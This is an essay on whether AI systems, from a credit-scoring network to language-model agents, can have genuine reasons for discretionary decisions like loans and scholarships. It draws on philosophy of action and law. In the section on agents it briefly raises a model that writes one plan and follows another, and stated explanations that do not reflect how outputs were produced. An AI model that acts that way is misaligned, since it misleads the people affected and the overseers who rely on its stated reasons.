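# Can an AI System Have Reasons for Its Discretionary Decisions?

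## What a reason is, and when a decision is discretionary

A reason for a decision is a consideration that counts in favour of it. People affected by a decision, such as a refused licence or grant, commonly ask for the reasons, and public bodies often have a legal duty to give them. Software now makes or helps make some of these decisions. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, lists bail and parole hearings, medical diagnosis, lending and welfare entitlements among the areas where trained statistical systems supplement or replace human deciders. More recently, officials have begun to use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can produce a decision and a fluent paragraph of reasons for it. It is unclear whether such a paragraph gives the system's reasons, somebody else's or nobody's. The question is hardest to answer when the rules would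 have allowed a different decision.

### Reasons and causes

Philosophers who write about action distinguish what favours an act from what moves someone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls a consideration that favours an act a normative reason, and one that guides someone in acting a motivating reason. Plainer names for them are *justifying reason* and *operative reason*. The entry's example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which favours it, and an honest Chancellor may introduce it for that reason. The same consideration then both justifies the tax and moves her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity favours the tax just as much in her case, but she did not act for that reason.

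Suppose the corrupt Chancellor tells the press that she wants to reduce obesity. That is her *stated reason*, meaning the reason given by the decider or in a text issued with the decision. It is a good reason for the tax, but it does not explain why the tax exists. If she thought of it only after deciding, so that it played no part in the decision, it is a *post hoc rationalisation*.

Some explanations do not cite a consideration that anyone acted on. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) gives the example of a person who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but it is a *mere cause* because he did not treat it as a point in favour of staying away. The same fact can become an operative reason if he keeps oversleeping and goes to see his doctor about it, because he then acts on it as a consideration in favour of going.

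Sandis accepts that there are reasons why robots behave as they do. Their programming supplies what he calls structuring causes, and their surroundings supply triggering ones. A car-park barrier, for example, rises because an engineer connected it to a sensor and because a car has just rolled over the sensor. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour the act. Philosophers disagree about this.

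Most philosophers hold that a justifying reason has to be true, because only facts can favour anything. An official who refuses a licence because the file wrongly records a conviction has an operative reason but no justifying one, though her mistake may be entirely reasonable. (Some philosophers would say that she has a "subjective" reason, meaning something she believes that makes her act reasonable.) A justifying reason doesn't have to be decisive. The fact that a joke is funny favours telling it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone counts against telling it. If neither consideration defeats the other, the speaker may either tell the joke or keep quiet. Public administration involves many choices like this, and the rules often leave them to a particular person to settle.

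### Discretion

Discretion here means the authority to choose among options that the governing rules all permit. Lawyers also use the word more loosely. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against the view that law is a set of rules that judges must step outside whenever the rules run out, and his argument depends on what "discretion" means. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 4 Dworkin, selections from Taking Rights Seriously*, explain his distinctions with examples from the army and sport.

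A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has to use judgement, since he cannot read experience off a list mechanically. But the order contains a standard, and he can get the answer wrong. If he is ordered to pick any five men, the order contains no standard for choosing among them. Dworkin calls this discretion in the strong sense. People also say that an umpire has discretion when they mean only that nobody can overturn his ruling. The umpire still has a standard to apply, and he can misapply it.

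A choice made with strong discretion is still open to criticism. If the second sergeant picks the five men who owe him money, he has obeyed his order, but his colleagues can condemn him by standards outside it.

Legal philosophers disagree about how much strong discretion the law contains. H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin was attacking, held that a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, so an official deciding about a bicycle or a skateboard has to look beyond the law and choose. Dworkin replied that the law also contains principles, such as that no one may profit from his own wrong, and that judges must weigh these even where no rule settles the case. On his account, a judge in a hard case is like the sergeant looking for experience. The dispute matters because a good reason should show that the decision was correct under the standard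 that applies, but if none applies, it can show only that the choice was a sensible one among those available.

A hypothetical scholarship fund accepts applicants with a household income below £25,000. An applicant with a household income of £24,000 is eligible, and the threshold and her income together are the whole reason. Anyone who knows both can work out the result, and it hardly matters whether a clerk or a spreadsheet made the comparison.

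Now suppose that two applicants, Adams and Baker, both fall under the threshold, but the fund has money for only one award and its scheme has no rule for ranking them. If the trustees choose Adams, the threshold explains why either applicant was eligible, but not why she got the award. They might prefer her because she has three children to support, even though Baker has better marks, but that preference would be their own and could not be derived from the scheme. They might also pick her without any reason to prefer her. If the scheme had required them to choose the applicant in greater need, they would have had a standard to apply, and Baker could have argued that they got it wrong.

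So giving reasons for a discretionary decision takes more than giving reasons for a threshold decision, where citing the rule and the facts is enough. The choice between Adams and Baker requires something further, and if a machine made the choice, it is unclear where to look for that.

### The purposes of giving reasons

A *duty to give reasons* is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state the grounds of a decision. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes this duty as requiring public administration to set out the legal grounds and how they apply to the relevant facts, so that the citizen can understand and contest the decision.

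*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) gathers the purposes that legal scholars assign to giving reasons, of which helping people contest decisions is only one. Having to write down reasons makes an official slower and more careful, and pushes her towards decisions she can defend. The possibility that someone will ask for reasons can have this effect even if nobody does. Written reasons help the person affected argue against the decision and estimate the chances of an appeal. They also leave a record for a reviewing court, which can insist on reasons without ruling on the more subjective question of whether the decision was reasonable. The paper adds that giving reasons treats the person affected as someone capable of judging them, and that people accept an authority more readily when it explains itself.

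Reasons also link one decision to later ones. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued this in an article called "Giving Reasons" and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that she carries one whenever rain is forecast. If a man gives to a charity because it feeds starving children, a friend who supports another charity that does the same can fairly ask him for a donation. If he refuses, he has to explain why, perhaps by pointing to a difference between the charities or saying that he is out of money. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on it. A court that gives a reason takes on a presumptive commitment to decide later cases the same way. Likewise, if trustees say that Adams won because of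 her children, next year's applicants can reasonably expect children to count again.

Courts do not always keep the commitment to apply their reasons again. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred buyers by race, reasoning that judicial enforcement turns private discrimination into state action. Applied in full, that reason would have covered many wills, contracts and trespass cases, but the Court declined to follow it there. Lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court gives a reason it will not apply again.

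Legal decisions often come without reasons. Juries give none for their verdicts, trial judges answer objections with a single word, and the US Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without explanation. When judges do write opinions, Schauer doubts that most are fully candid. The Legal Realists, a school of American lawyers prominent in the 1930s, held that a judge usually settles on a preferred outcome immediately and only then looks for legal support. Even judges unsympathetic to the Realists speak of judgments that "will not write", meaning that they cannot compose an acceptable opinion to support them. This evidence means that post hoc reasons are ordinary in human decision-making, so an AI system should not have to meet a standard of candour that judges miss. It also suggests that reasons composed after a decision can still constrain it, since a judge who cannot write an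 acceptable opinion may have to think again.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that anything similar happens with machines. Most of the purposes they list depend on putting pressure on a human decider, who worries about her reputation and about what a reviewing court will think. A prediction system doesn't feel that pressure. They conclude that machine-generated explanations for the people affected do badly at improving decisions, supporting due process and respecting human agency. They think these explanations do well only at making decisions acceptable, which worries them because a persuasive explanation can win acceptance for a bad decision. The argument is strong against a system that computes a result and adds an explanation afterwards. It is weaker where an official must sign the letter and answer for it, since she still feels the pressure. It also needs to be re-examined for language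 models, because some generate their reasoning before their answer.

### How a language model chooses and explains

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers set its internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it to predict vast amounts of existing text. They then adjust the numbers so that its output follows instructions and scores well with the people or automatic checks that grade it.

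Suppose the trustees give such a model both files and ask it for a name. The text so far consists of their instructions and the files. From this the model computes a score for every candidate next word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If only the two names have any real chance, and their scores are *a* for Adams and *b* for Baker, the formula is

p(Adams) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

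where T, called the temperature, is a setting that the operator can usually adjust. With scores of 2.0 and 1.6 and a temperature of 1, Adams has a probability of about 60% and Baker about 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 Adams rises to about 69%. The software then does one of two things. It may draw a word at random in line with the probabilities, in which case the same two files will produce Baker in roughly four runs out of ten. Or it may take the most probable word, which is Adams. It adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the word after that.

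If the trustees now ask why, the model again continues the text one word at a time. The text now contains the files, the name and the question. Because the name is Adams, the continuation is likely to be about Adams's merits, so the output mentions her three children. If the draw had picked Baker, the output would probably have mentioned Baker's marks just as confidently. The model has no separate record of how it decided that it could look up. It may reuse internal calculations from earlier in the text, but those are also calculations on that text.

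The explanation could still be true. The children may well have raised Adams's score, and the same lines in her file may have shaped both the choice and the explanation. But with a random draw, the children can explain only why Adams had a 60% chance when she might otherwise have had, say, 45%, not why the draw came out as it did.

Many current models generate a passage of reasoning before they give an answer. Each word depends on the words before it and never on the words after it, so a paragraph about dependants can affect which name the model gives only if it comes before the name. Even then, it may not have changed the result. The files alone may have favoured Adams so heavily that almost any reasoning would have ended with her, and finding out requires an experiment.

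Schauer's point about commitment also looks different here, because the model starts from a new text when it handles next year's applicants, and that text doesn't include this year's reason unless the operator puts it there. The model may favour dependants again because its internal numbers are the same, but that would be a regularity in its behaviour, not an effect of the reason it gave before. The trustees can adopt the reason as their own policy and hold themselves to it.

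### Effect, ownership and justification

Someone who calls a model's stated reason artificial might mean that it had no effect on the decision. For example, the output mentions Adams's three children, but Adams would have won without them. They might instead mean that the reason belongs to someone else. If the trustees wrote "prefer applicants with dependants" into the instructions, the model was only applying their preference. A more sweeping objection is that no AI system can have reasons at all, because nothing in it treats one thing as counting in favour of another. On that view, even an accurate explanation of what produced the output identifies only a cause, just as oversleeping was only the cause of the missed lecture.

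These objections require different evidence, and a single answer to "was that the real reason?" conflates them. Asking three separate questions works better, and the questions apply to people as well as machines.

The usual way to find out whether a stated consideration affected a decision is to change the cited fact, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the decision changes. For example, someone could remove the children from Adams's file, run the model again (many times if its output is random), and compare how often she wins with and without them. This counterfactual test identifies causes, but it can't distinguish an operative reason from a mere cause. Oversleeping passes the test because the man would have made the lecture if he had woken up on time, yet it wasn't his reason for missing it.

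The reason for a decision made with an AI system may belong to any of several parties, such as the system, the developers who trained it, the official who wrote its instructions, or the official who received its output. An official who reads the output, agrees with it and decides on that ground makes the reason her own, whoever wrote the words, but she does not if she signs without reading. The reason may also be nobody's, if the consideration came from no one's instructions, no one adopted it, and the system is not the kind of thing that can act on considerations.

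*Does it justify the decision?* The cited fact must be true, the rules must allow the decider to rely on it, and it must carry enough weight against the opposing considerations. This does not depend on the other two questions. The corrupt Chancellor's talk of obesity justifies the tax even though it fails on effect and ownership. Justification is also the easiest of the three requirements to meet in discretionary decisions, because the rules by definition permit more than one outcome and there are often good reasons for each. Having three children is a respectable ground for choosing Adams, but better marks would have been one for choosing Baker, so a convincing paragraph in favour of Adams is weak evidence of how she came to be chosen.

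## A credit classifier and the dispute over whether a model has reasons

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, invented a case to ask what the output of an AI system means. Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives her bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank refuses her because software named SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor. No employee takes part. In later chapters, Cappelen and Dever simplify the output to a label, "high risk".

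SmartCredit is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple calculating units joined by weighted connections. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and its input for Lucie is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. Lucie wants to know what in her history counted against her. It might have been her income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input and what arithmetic the network performed, but it can't tell her how the network assessed them.

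Suppose the law neither requires nor forbids the bank to lend to Lucie. The refusal is then discretionary, but the bank exercised that discretion when it decided to refuse everyone SmartCredit labels high risk. It could have sent those files to a loan officer instead. Explaining the refusal therefore means explaining two steps, from Lucie's file to the label and from the label to the refusal.

### How the label could mean "high risk"

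Cappelen and Dever start with meaning because they think reasons require it. Lucie can ask for a justification only if the system has made some claim about her, and whatever justifies that claim must also have content, such as that her income is low. They acknowledge that this simplifies a long debate, since some philosophers take justifying reasons to be facts and others take operative reasons to be mental states.

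Cappelen and Dever adapt a theory of names by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Richard Feynman's parents name him, other people pick up the name from them, and eventually a stranger can use it to refer to the physicist while knowing almost nothing about him. The history of the name determines whom the stranger is talking about, and nobody could discover this by looking inside the stranger's head. They argue that looking inside the network is equally unhelpful, and that its training plays the same role as the name's history.

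Programmers collect past cases, mark each one "high risk" or "low risk", and run the network on them. A formula such as the Brier score then measures how far the outputs are from the marks. The Brier score is the average, across all cases, of the squared gap between the network's probability of high risk and the mark, counted as 1 for high risk and 0 for low. If the network assigns 0.8 to a case marked high risk, the squared gap is 0.04. If the same case were marked low risk, the squared gap would be 0.64. The software adjusts the weights to lower the average squared gap and repeats the process many times. On this account, the label comes to mean "high risk" because every adjustment was made to match that mark.

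What the label means depends on where the marks came from. In the original story, SmartCredit learned to reproduce scores that human credit assessors had given to millions of past customers. If the label stands for whatever the cases with the same mark had in common, it may mean only that an assessor would have scored Lucie badly. If it stands for what the programmers intended to mark, it means she is likely to default. Cappelen and Dever leave the choice open, but Lucie would need different evidence to dispute each claim.

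A sceptic might say that the bank doesn't need the label to mean anything. It could treat the label as evidence of risk, as a sailor treats a falling barometer as evidence of a storm. Cappelen and Dever reply that the label is good evidence only if the network reliably responds to risk. Training, they say, establishes only that the network responds to some complicated pattern that most of the high-risk cases had and most of the others lacked. The pattern may not match the risk in new cases, as when a few bits of coloured tape stop an image classifier from recognising a stop sign. They admit that this doesn't refute the sceptic, and that their own account, if it works, explains how SmartCredit can classify Lucie as high risk but not why it did.

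### Beliefs and goals by analogy

Zerilli tries to explain why, drawing on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies physics to the thing's parts, one who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its designers intended, and one who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and works out what an agent with its beliefs and goals would do. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Tracing its electrons would take far too long, but someone who assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the position can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well and in detail has beliefs and goals in the sense that matters.

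In SmartCredit's case, the entries in Lucie's file would play the role of beliefs about her. The generalisations that training left in the weights would play the role of background beliefs, for example that people with low incomes and recent missed payments tend to default. The goal would be to assign risk labels. Zerilli concedes that this is a trivial goal for a system that only reproduces the responses it learned, but he thinks it still helps predict what the system will do. Someone who knows what a parole officer believes about reoffending can't predict what she will do without also knowing that her job is to decide who should be released. Zerilli claims only that something in networks plays the part that beliefs play when we interpret people, not that networks literally have beliefs.

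Zerilli argues that this is good enough because we ask no more of human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, the public can judge the ban without examining the councillors' brains, once it knows that the council wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary. Brains are as opaque as networks, so he thinks a network that replaces a person should meet the same standard unless there is some special reason to ask for more. Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that a justification does not require a description of the mechanism, since people have long justified their decisions to each other without knowing anything about neurons.

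Zerilli also requires the explanation to predict what the system does with other inputs. He cites work by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on a tool that American agencies use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The tool used 137 variables, but just two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict its scores. An explanation that cited those two would be short and testable, and a lawyer could challenge it.

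This is a strong argument that Lucie could assess her refusal without following 150,000 connections, but a less convincing one that SmartCredit had a reason. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age without using race. Because race correlates with both, an explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, and he would call it valuable though somewhat misleading. But the model may never have computed anything about race. An explanation's accurate predictions therefore do not show that it identifies the consideration on which the system acted, if it acted on any.

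*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also disputes the comparison with human officials. It argues that people who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later conduct to fit it. A loan officer who tells Lucie that her income is too low will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant who earns the same. Software that generates explanations of a classifier puts no such pressure on the classifier. The argument is close to Schauer's point that a reason commits the person who gives it. The bank could respond by binding itself, for instance by retraining SmartCredit whenever its labels depart from the reasons the bank has given customers. That would make the labels consistent with the reasons, but the bank, rather than SmartCredit, would be regulating itself.

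### Responsibility and success

Other defenders of reason explanations begin with the person who has to act on the output. Suppose a loan officer at the bank makes the final decision. She thinks Lucie should get the mortgage, but then sees that the network's label counts against it. If the label is all she sees, she can't tell whether the network has detected something she missed or has a fault, so either choice is arbitrary. If the network has marked Lucie down for something that stands in for Lucie's ethnicity, an officer who follows the label discriminates without being able to know it, and it is hard to blame her.

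To settle the disagreement, the officer needs to know what counted against Lucie and how heavily. Her information may differ from the network's, for example on whether Lucie earns £24,000 or £42,000. The disagreement may also be about what a fact shows. A short employment history normally counts against an applicant, but less so if she has just qualified as a doctor. A large deposit counts in her favour unless she borrowed it. Explanations in terms of reasons set out how such facts bear on the decision and on one another, and people already use these explanations to resolve disagreements. But telling the officer that Lucie would have passed with another £5,000 a year does not reveal whether Lucie's income counted against her directly or cancelled out something in her favour.

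This argument counts a piece of information as the system's operative reason if it plays the right role in determining the recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of anything. An explanation in this form would help the officer, but the network's calculation may not divide into considerations for and against. If it doesn't, the explanation will describe a weighing of reasons that never took place. Defenders can reply that a simpler model is accurate enough if it behaves like the original for files similar to Lucie's, and that explanations of human action simplify too.

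Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue more directly in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain AI systems' outputs by the systems' own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. One could naturally continue that a credit system works well only if its labels fit the facts that favour them, for new applicants as well as for those in the training data. Luck can't explain such a record, so the system must be responding to those facts. If responding reliably to facts that favour an output is enough for having them as reasons, then the system has reasons.

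The last step is the most doubtful, but the one before it is also open to doubt. Cappelen and Dever's stop sign example shows how a system can perform well by tracking a pattern that usually accompanies the relevant fact. SmartCredit might predict defaults accurately from which films people like. Its success would then be good evidence that it had found something correlated with default, but not that it had responded to the facts that make lending to someone unwise.

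### Taking something to favour a decision

The functional notion seems to leave out Sandis's condition that an agent must take a consideration to favour what it does. If low income raised Lucie's risk score, it explains her label, but so far only in the way that oversleeping explained the missed lecture. Sandis thinks this matters because we should want machines to make important decisions for reasons.

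A defender of the functional notion will answer that "taking" low income to favour the label amounts to giving it the appropriate weight. But a thermostat also gives the temperature an appropriate weight. Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to thermostats, and anyone who agrees with him can accept that they have reasons of a very thin kind. Those who disagree have to say what more is needed. Zerilli allows that some systems may be too simple for anything in them to resemble a decision, which suggests that having reasons is a matter of degree. If so, SmartCredit falls between a thermostat and a loan officer, probably nearer to the thermostat, because it can do only one thing with its inputs.

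Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. He divides accounts of reason explanation into two families and holds that neither fits current methods for explaining opaque models. Causal or dispositional accounts explain an action by states of the agent that produce it or dispose the agent towards it. On these accounts, the states must also ground a normative attitude, meaning that the agent regards something as a point in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.

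On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decider's perspective. Whoever provides the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decider saw things that way. Lucie might ask the loan officer why a low income matters. The officer could say that people with little money to spare miss repayments, that the bank loses money when they do, and that borrowers can lose their homes. Lucie recognises these concerns, even if she thinks the officer has exaggerated them. Someone explaining SmartCredit's output could not answer even her first question of this kind.

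Zerilli could reply that past customers with low incomes defaulted more often. That explains how the association got into the weights, but it does not show that anything in SmartCredit regards default as worth avoiding, and Graff requires concerns of that sort. The bank has them, so it can keep answering Lucie's questions, but only from its own perspective. Graff's objection seems right for a classifier with such a narrow range of behaviour. He concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better and warns that describing their outputs in terms of reasons may lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

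Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises a similar problem by asking why people want explanations. Their motives often call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. A passage quoted by the Canadian writer Stephen Downes makes the point more strongly, comparing the request to asking a cloud why it rained and arguing that asking for reasons treats the source of the decision as a rational being. Downes objects that humans do not work that way either. He may be right about how people reach decisions, but a loan officer, unlike a cloud, may change her mind if she can't justify a refusal when Lucie asks.

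### "Because income was low"

Suppose the bank now runs a feature-importance method on Lucie's refusal. Such methods estimate how much each entry in the input contributed to an output, often by running the counterfactual test on one entry at a time. SmartCredit gave Lucie a 0.62 probability of being high risk, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. Replacing her income of £24,000 with the average applicant's £38,000 lowers the probability to 0.44, a drop of 0.18. Removing her late payments instead lowers it to 0.57, a drop of 0.05. The software therefore reports that income contributed most.

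The bank might then write to Lucie that it refused her because her income was low. The importance score does not yet support that claim, even as a statement of cause. The score depends on which income the bank compared hers with. If the bank had used the average income in Lucie's town, say £25,000, replacing her income with that figure would have changed hardly anything, and her late payments would have had the highest score. The score also shows only that her income entry mattered, not that it mattered because it was low. The network might have learned that applicants who enter round numbers are often guessing, in which case £23,950 would have given her a lower predicted risk than £24,000. To rule this out, the bank has to vary her income and other applicants' incomes and check whether the predicted risk generally rises as income falls.

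Suppose it does. Then low income is a cause of the label, which is the most the counterfactual test can show. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, observe that people affected by a decision ask both how the outcome arose and why it is right, and that answering the first question doesn't directly address the second. The word "because" makes the two easy to confuse. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes an explanatory use, which concerns a supposed fact, from a reason-giving use, which concerns the agent's belief. "The pipes burst because it froze" is explanatory, while "She stayed at home because it was freezing" will normally be understood as giving her reason. Lucie will read the bank's letter as giving a reason, although the evidence supports only the explanatory reading.

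Whether low income is a reason for refusing a loan, and not only a cause, depends partly on how its weight changes with other information. A loan officer who refuses Lucie because of her low income thinks Lucie will struggle to repay. If the officer learns that Lucie is on unpaid leave and returns to a well-paid job next month, or that a wealthy relative has guaranteed the loan, the income figure matters much less. The bank can look for the same pattern in SmartCredit by adding a guarantor to the file and checking whether the network gives income less weight. If the network penalises low income just as heavily, it is reacting to the number without treating it as a sign of difficulty in repaying. If it discounts low income whenever something else secures the loan, including in combinations that were rare in its training data, there is a much better case for calling low income its operative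 reason in the functional sense. The file must record guarantors and unpaid leave, or the network can't take them into account.

Sandis and Graff could still object that the network only has the right pattern of responses and that nothing in it takes low income to count against Lucie. Further tests on the file will not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether taking something to be a reason consists in having such a pattern.

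The second step, from the label to the refusal, is easier to explain. The bank adopted a rule against lending to high-risk applicants because it believes such lending is a bad idea. "We refused you because we classed you as high risk" therefore states an operative reason of the bank's, even if SmartCredit has no reasons. "We refused you because your income was low" would state another only if the bank had also adopted low income as a ground for refusal. It could do so by examining and approving the generalisation that SmartCredit uses, or by having an officer confirm the refusal on that basis. Otherwise, low income explains the label but is nobody's reason for refusing Lucie.

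### How a company can have a reason

It may seem odd to say that a bank has a reason but its software doesn't, since the bank has no mind of its own either. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that companies and AI systems can both be agents without being human. On his account, an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on them.

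An example from List's earlier work with Philip Pettit, adapted here to a bank, shows why a company's reasons can differ from those of its staff. Suppose a three-person credit committee must refuse an applicant only if her income is too low *and* her job is insecure.

| | Income too low? | Job insecure? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
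| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on the outcome, they grant the loan by two to one. If the committee instead votes on each ground and applies the rule to the results, it refuses the loan and records both grounds as its reasons, even though only one of the three members accepts both. The committee still has a reason in a robust sense, because it adopted the grounds by a procedure it recognises and has to apply them to the next applicant.

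The example removes one objection to saying that SmartCredit has reasons, namely that reasons must occur in a single mind. But each committee member understands what low income is and why it bears on a loan, and the committee can answer Lucie, hear that it has the wrong figure, and vote again. None of the units in SmartCredit's 128-unit layers understands the question, and SmartCredit has no procedure for reconsidering. The bank as a whole does, and SmartCredit might be best seen as one of the bank's instruments, like the credit reports it buys. But if the bank follows SmartCredit's label automatically and nobody ever examines it, the bank has delegated the choice of grounds to something that can't answer for them.

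### Replacing the classifier with an agent

Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with an agent, a language model that can use other software over a series of steps. The bank instructs it to keep defaults low and treat applicants fairly. The agent writes a plan, asks Lucie for recent payslips, calculates that repayments would take 48% of her income, checks for a guarantor, and refuses the loan, explaining why in a paragraph. Several of the arguments about SmartCredit lead to different conclusions about this agent.

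The account of meaning is easier to apply to a language model than to SmartCredit. SmartCredit had not picked up words from anyone, so Cappelen and Dever had to find a substitute in its training. A language model learned its words from people who were already using them to talk about incomes and loans, so it is more like the stranger who has picked up Feynman's name. It may still lack the intention to use words as the people it learned them from did, which Kripke thought necessary.

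The intentional stance is also more useful here, because the agent's goal is no longer trivial. Treating the agent as trying to find out whether Lucie can repay explains why it asked for payslips and predicts that it will ask about a guarantor. But Zerilli assumed good faith because classifiers are too simple to have deceptive motives, and that assumption doesn't carry over to a system that can write one plan and follow another.

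Graff's interpretative objection is weaker against the agent, which can produce an answer if Lucie asks why low income matters, and another when she questions that. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the "explanations" such models produce are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process behind the output. Experiments on stated reasons can test whether this is so in a given case. Graff's other objection still stands, since it remains unclear what inside the model could amount to regarding something as a point in favour. A defender could now point to the plan, though, because it feeds into the model's later steps. If the plan contains the sentence "income is low, so look for a guarantor" and the agent looks for one as a result, the sentence has played much the same part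 as an intention would. It has also regulated what the agent did next, at least while it remained in the text the model was working from.

The change matters most for an argument that hardly applied to SmartCredit. The American philosopher Robert Brandom describes giving a reason as a move in a social practice. People who give reasons undertake commitments, and if those commitments turn out to be incompatible, they lose their entitlement to them and have to repair or withdraw what they said. If being a rational agent means taking part in this practice, a system that can give and ask for reasons might qualify, whatever happens inside it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses Brandom's standard to ask whether a language model that explains itself is taking part in the practice or only producing text that looks like it. His test case is a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether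 governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

The bank's agent can respond to many challenges as it should. It asks Lucie for evidence, and if she shows that it misread her salary, it can withdraw the refusal. A harder challenge is that it lent to someone with the same figures yesterday. A loan officer would have to find a relevant difference or admit that one of the decisions was wrong, and she would be expected to stick to her answer in later cases. The agent can produce a plausible difference on request, but, as with the scholarship model, that answer won't affect the next applicant's case unless the bank adds it to the agent's instructions. If the bank doesn't, Lucie can only hold the bank to what its software wrote.

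## A model choosing between options its instructions leave open

A loan officer who treats two similar applicants differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. Sometimes, though, no difference between applicants settles which one to choose. Suppose the scholarship fund must choose between Ahmed and Brown for its next award. Ahmed's marks slipped in the year he spent caring for his sick father. Brown has better marks and runs a reading club for younger pupils. As before, the trustees have no rule for ranking applicants, and they ask a language model to pick one of the two. Whether the model could have a reason for its choice depends partly on whether anyone could have a reason to choose one applicant over the other.

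### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. For them, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes. She picks when she is indifferent and takes one anyway. Sunstein draws the same distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*, where he says that people choose on the basis of reasons and pick without them. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally nourishing piles of hay. A sensible animal would eat from one of them, because it has a reason to eat, even though it has no reason to prefer that pile.

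Picking is common because the options don't have to be identical. Pettigrew notes in a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collection *Normal Rationality* that people can also pick when the differences they know of don't affect the options' value, or when they don't know what the differences are. For example, a trustee who has two names and no time to open the files can only pick.

According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons fail to single out an option falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. This might be a shopper's glance happening to land on one can of soup, or the random draw in a language model that selects its words that way. The paper also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Presumably a trustee who picks Ahmed over Brown has to defend her decision to stop looking for reasons, since she has no reason for preferring Ahmed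 and can only tell Brown that either of them would have done.

### Options on a par

Unlike two cans of soup, Ahmed and Brown each have plenty in their favor, which tossing a coin seems to ignore. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, accepts that picking is the right response to equally good options but argues that many difficult choices are not between equals. Applied to the scholarship, her argument goes as follows.

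1. Neither applicant is a better candidate than the other.
2. Ahmed with a slightly higher mark in one exam would be a better candidate than Ahmed as he is.
3. Ahmed with the higher mark would still not be a better candidate than Brown.
4. If Ahmed and Brown were equally good, the higher mark would have put him ahead of her. So they are not equally good.

Chang uses cases in which a person's own judgement settles the facts to answer the objection that one applicant really is better and the trustees just can't tell which. Someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie can be sure that neither tastes better to her now, and that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't change this. The desserts also seem comparable, because a thimbleful of sorbet would clearly be worse than a large slice of pie. Chang concludes that they are *on a par*, meaning that they differ in value and the difference has a size,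 but it favours neither.

| How the options compare | Difference in value | Fitting response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Favours one option | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | Has a size but favours neither | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | None can be stated | "Plump" for one, which is not an exercise of reason |

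Many philosophers doubt that there is a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. Some think that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, attacks a different argument of Chang's, which uses a chain of small improvements to link a clearly inferior option to a hard case. He thinks this argument probably fails in the same way as the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. But the small-improvement argument doesn't use such a chain, and even someone who rejects parity has to explain why a slightly higher exam mark wouldn't settle the award.

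Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to choose one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and her commitment gives that excitement a weight it didn't have before. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Or she can drift into law because it pleases her parents, without committing herself to any feature of it.

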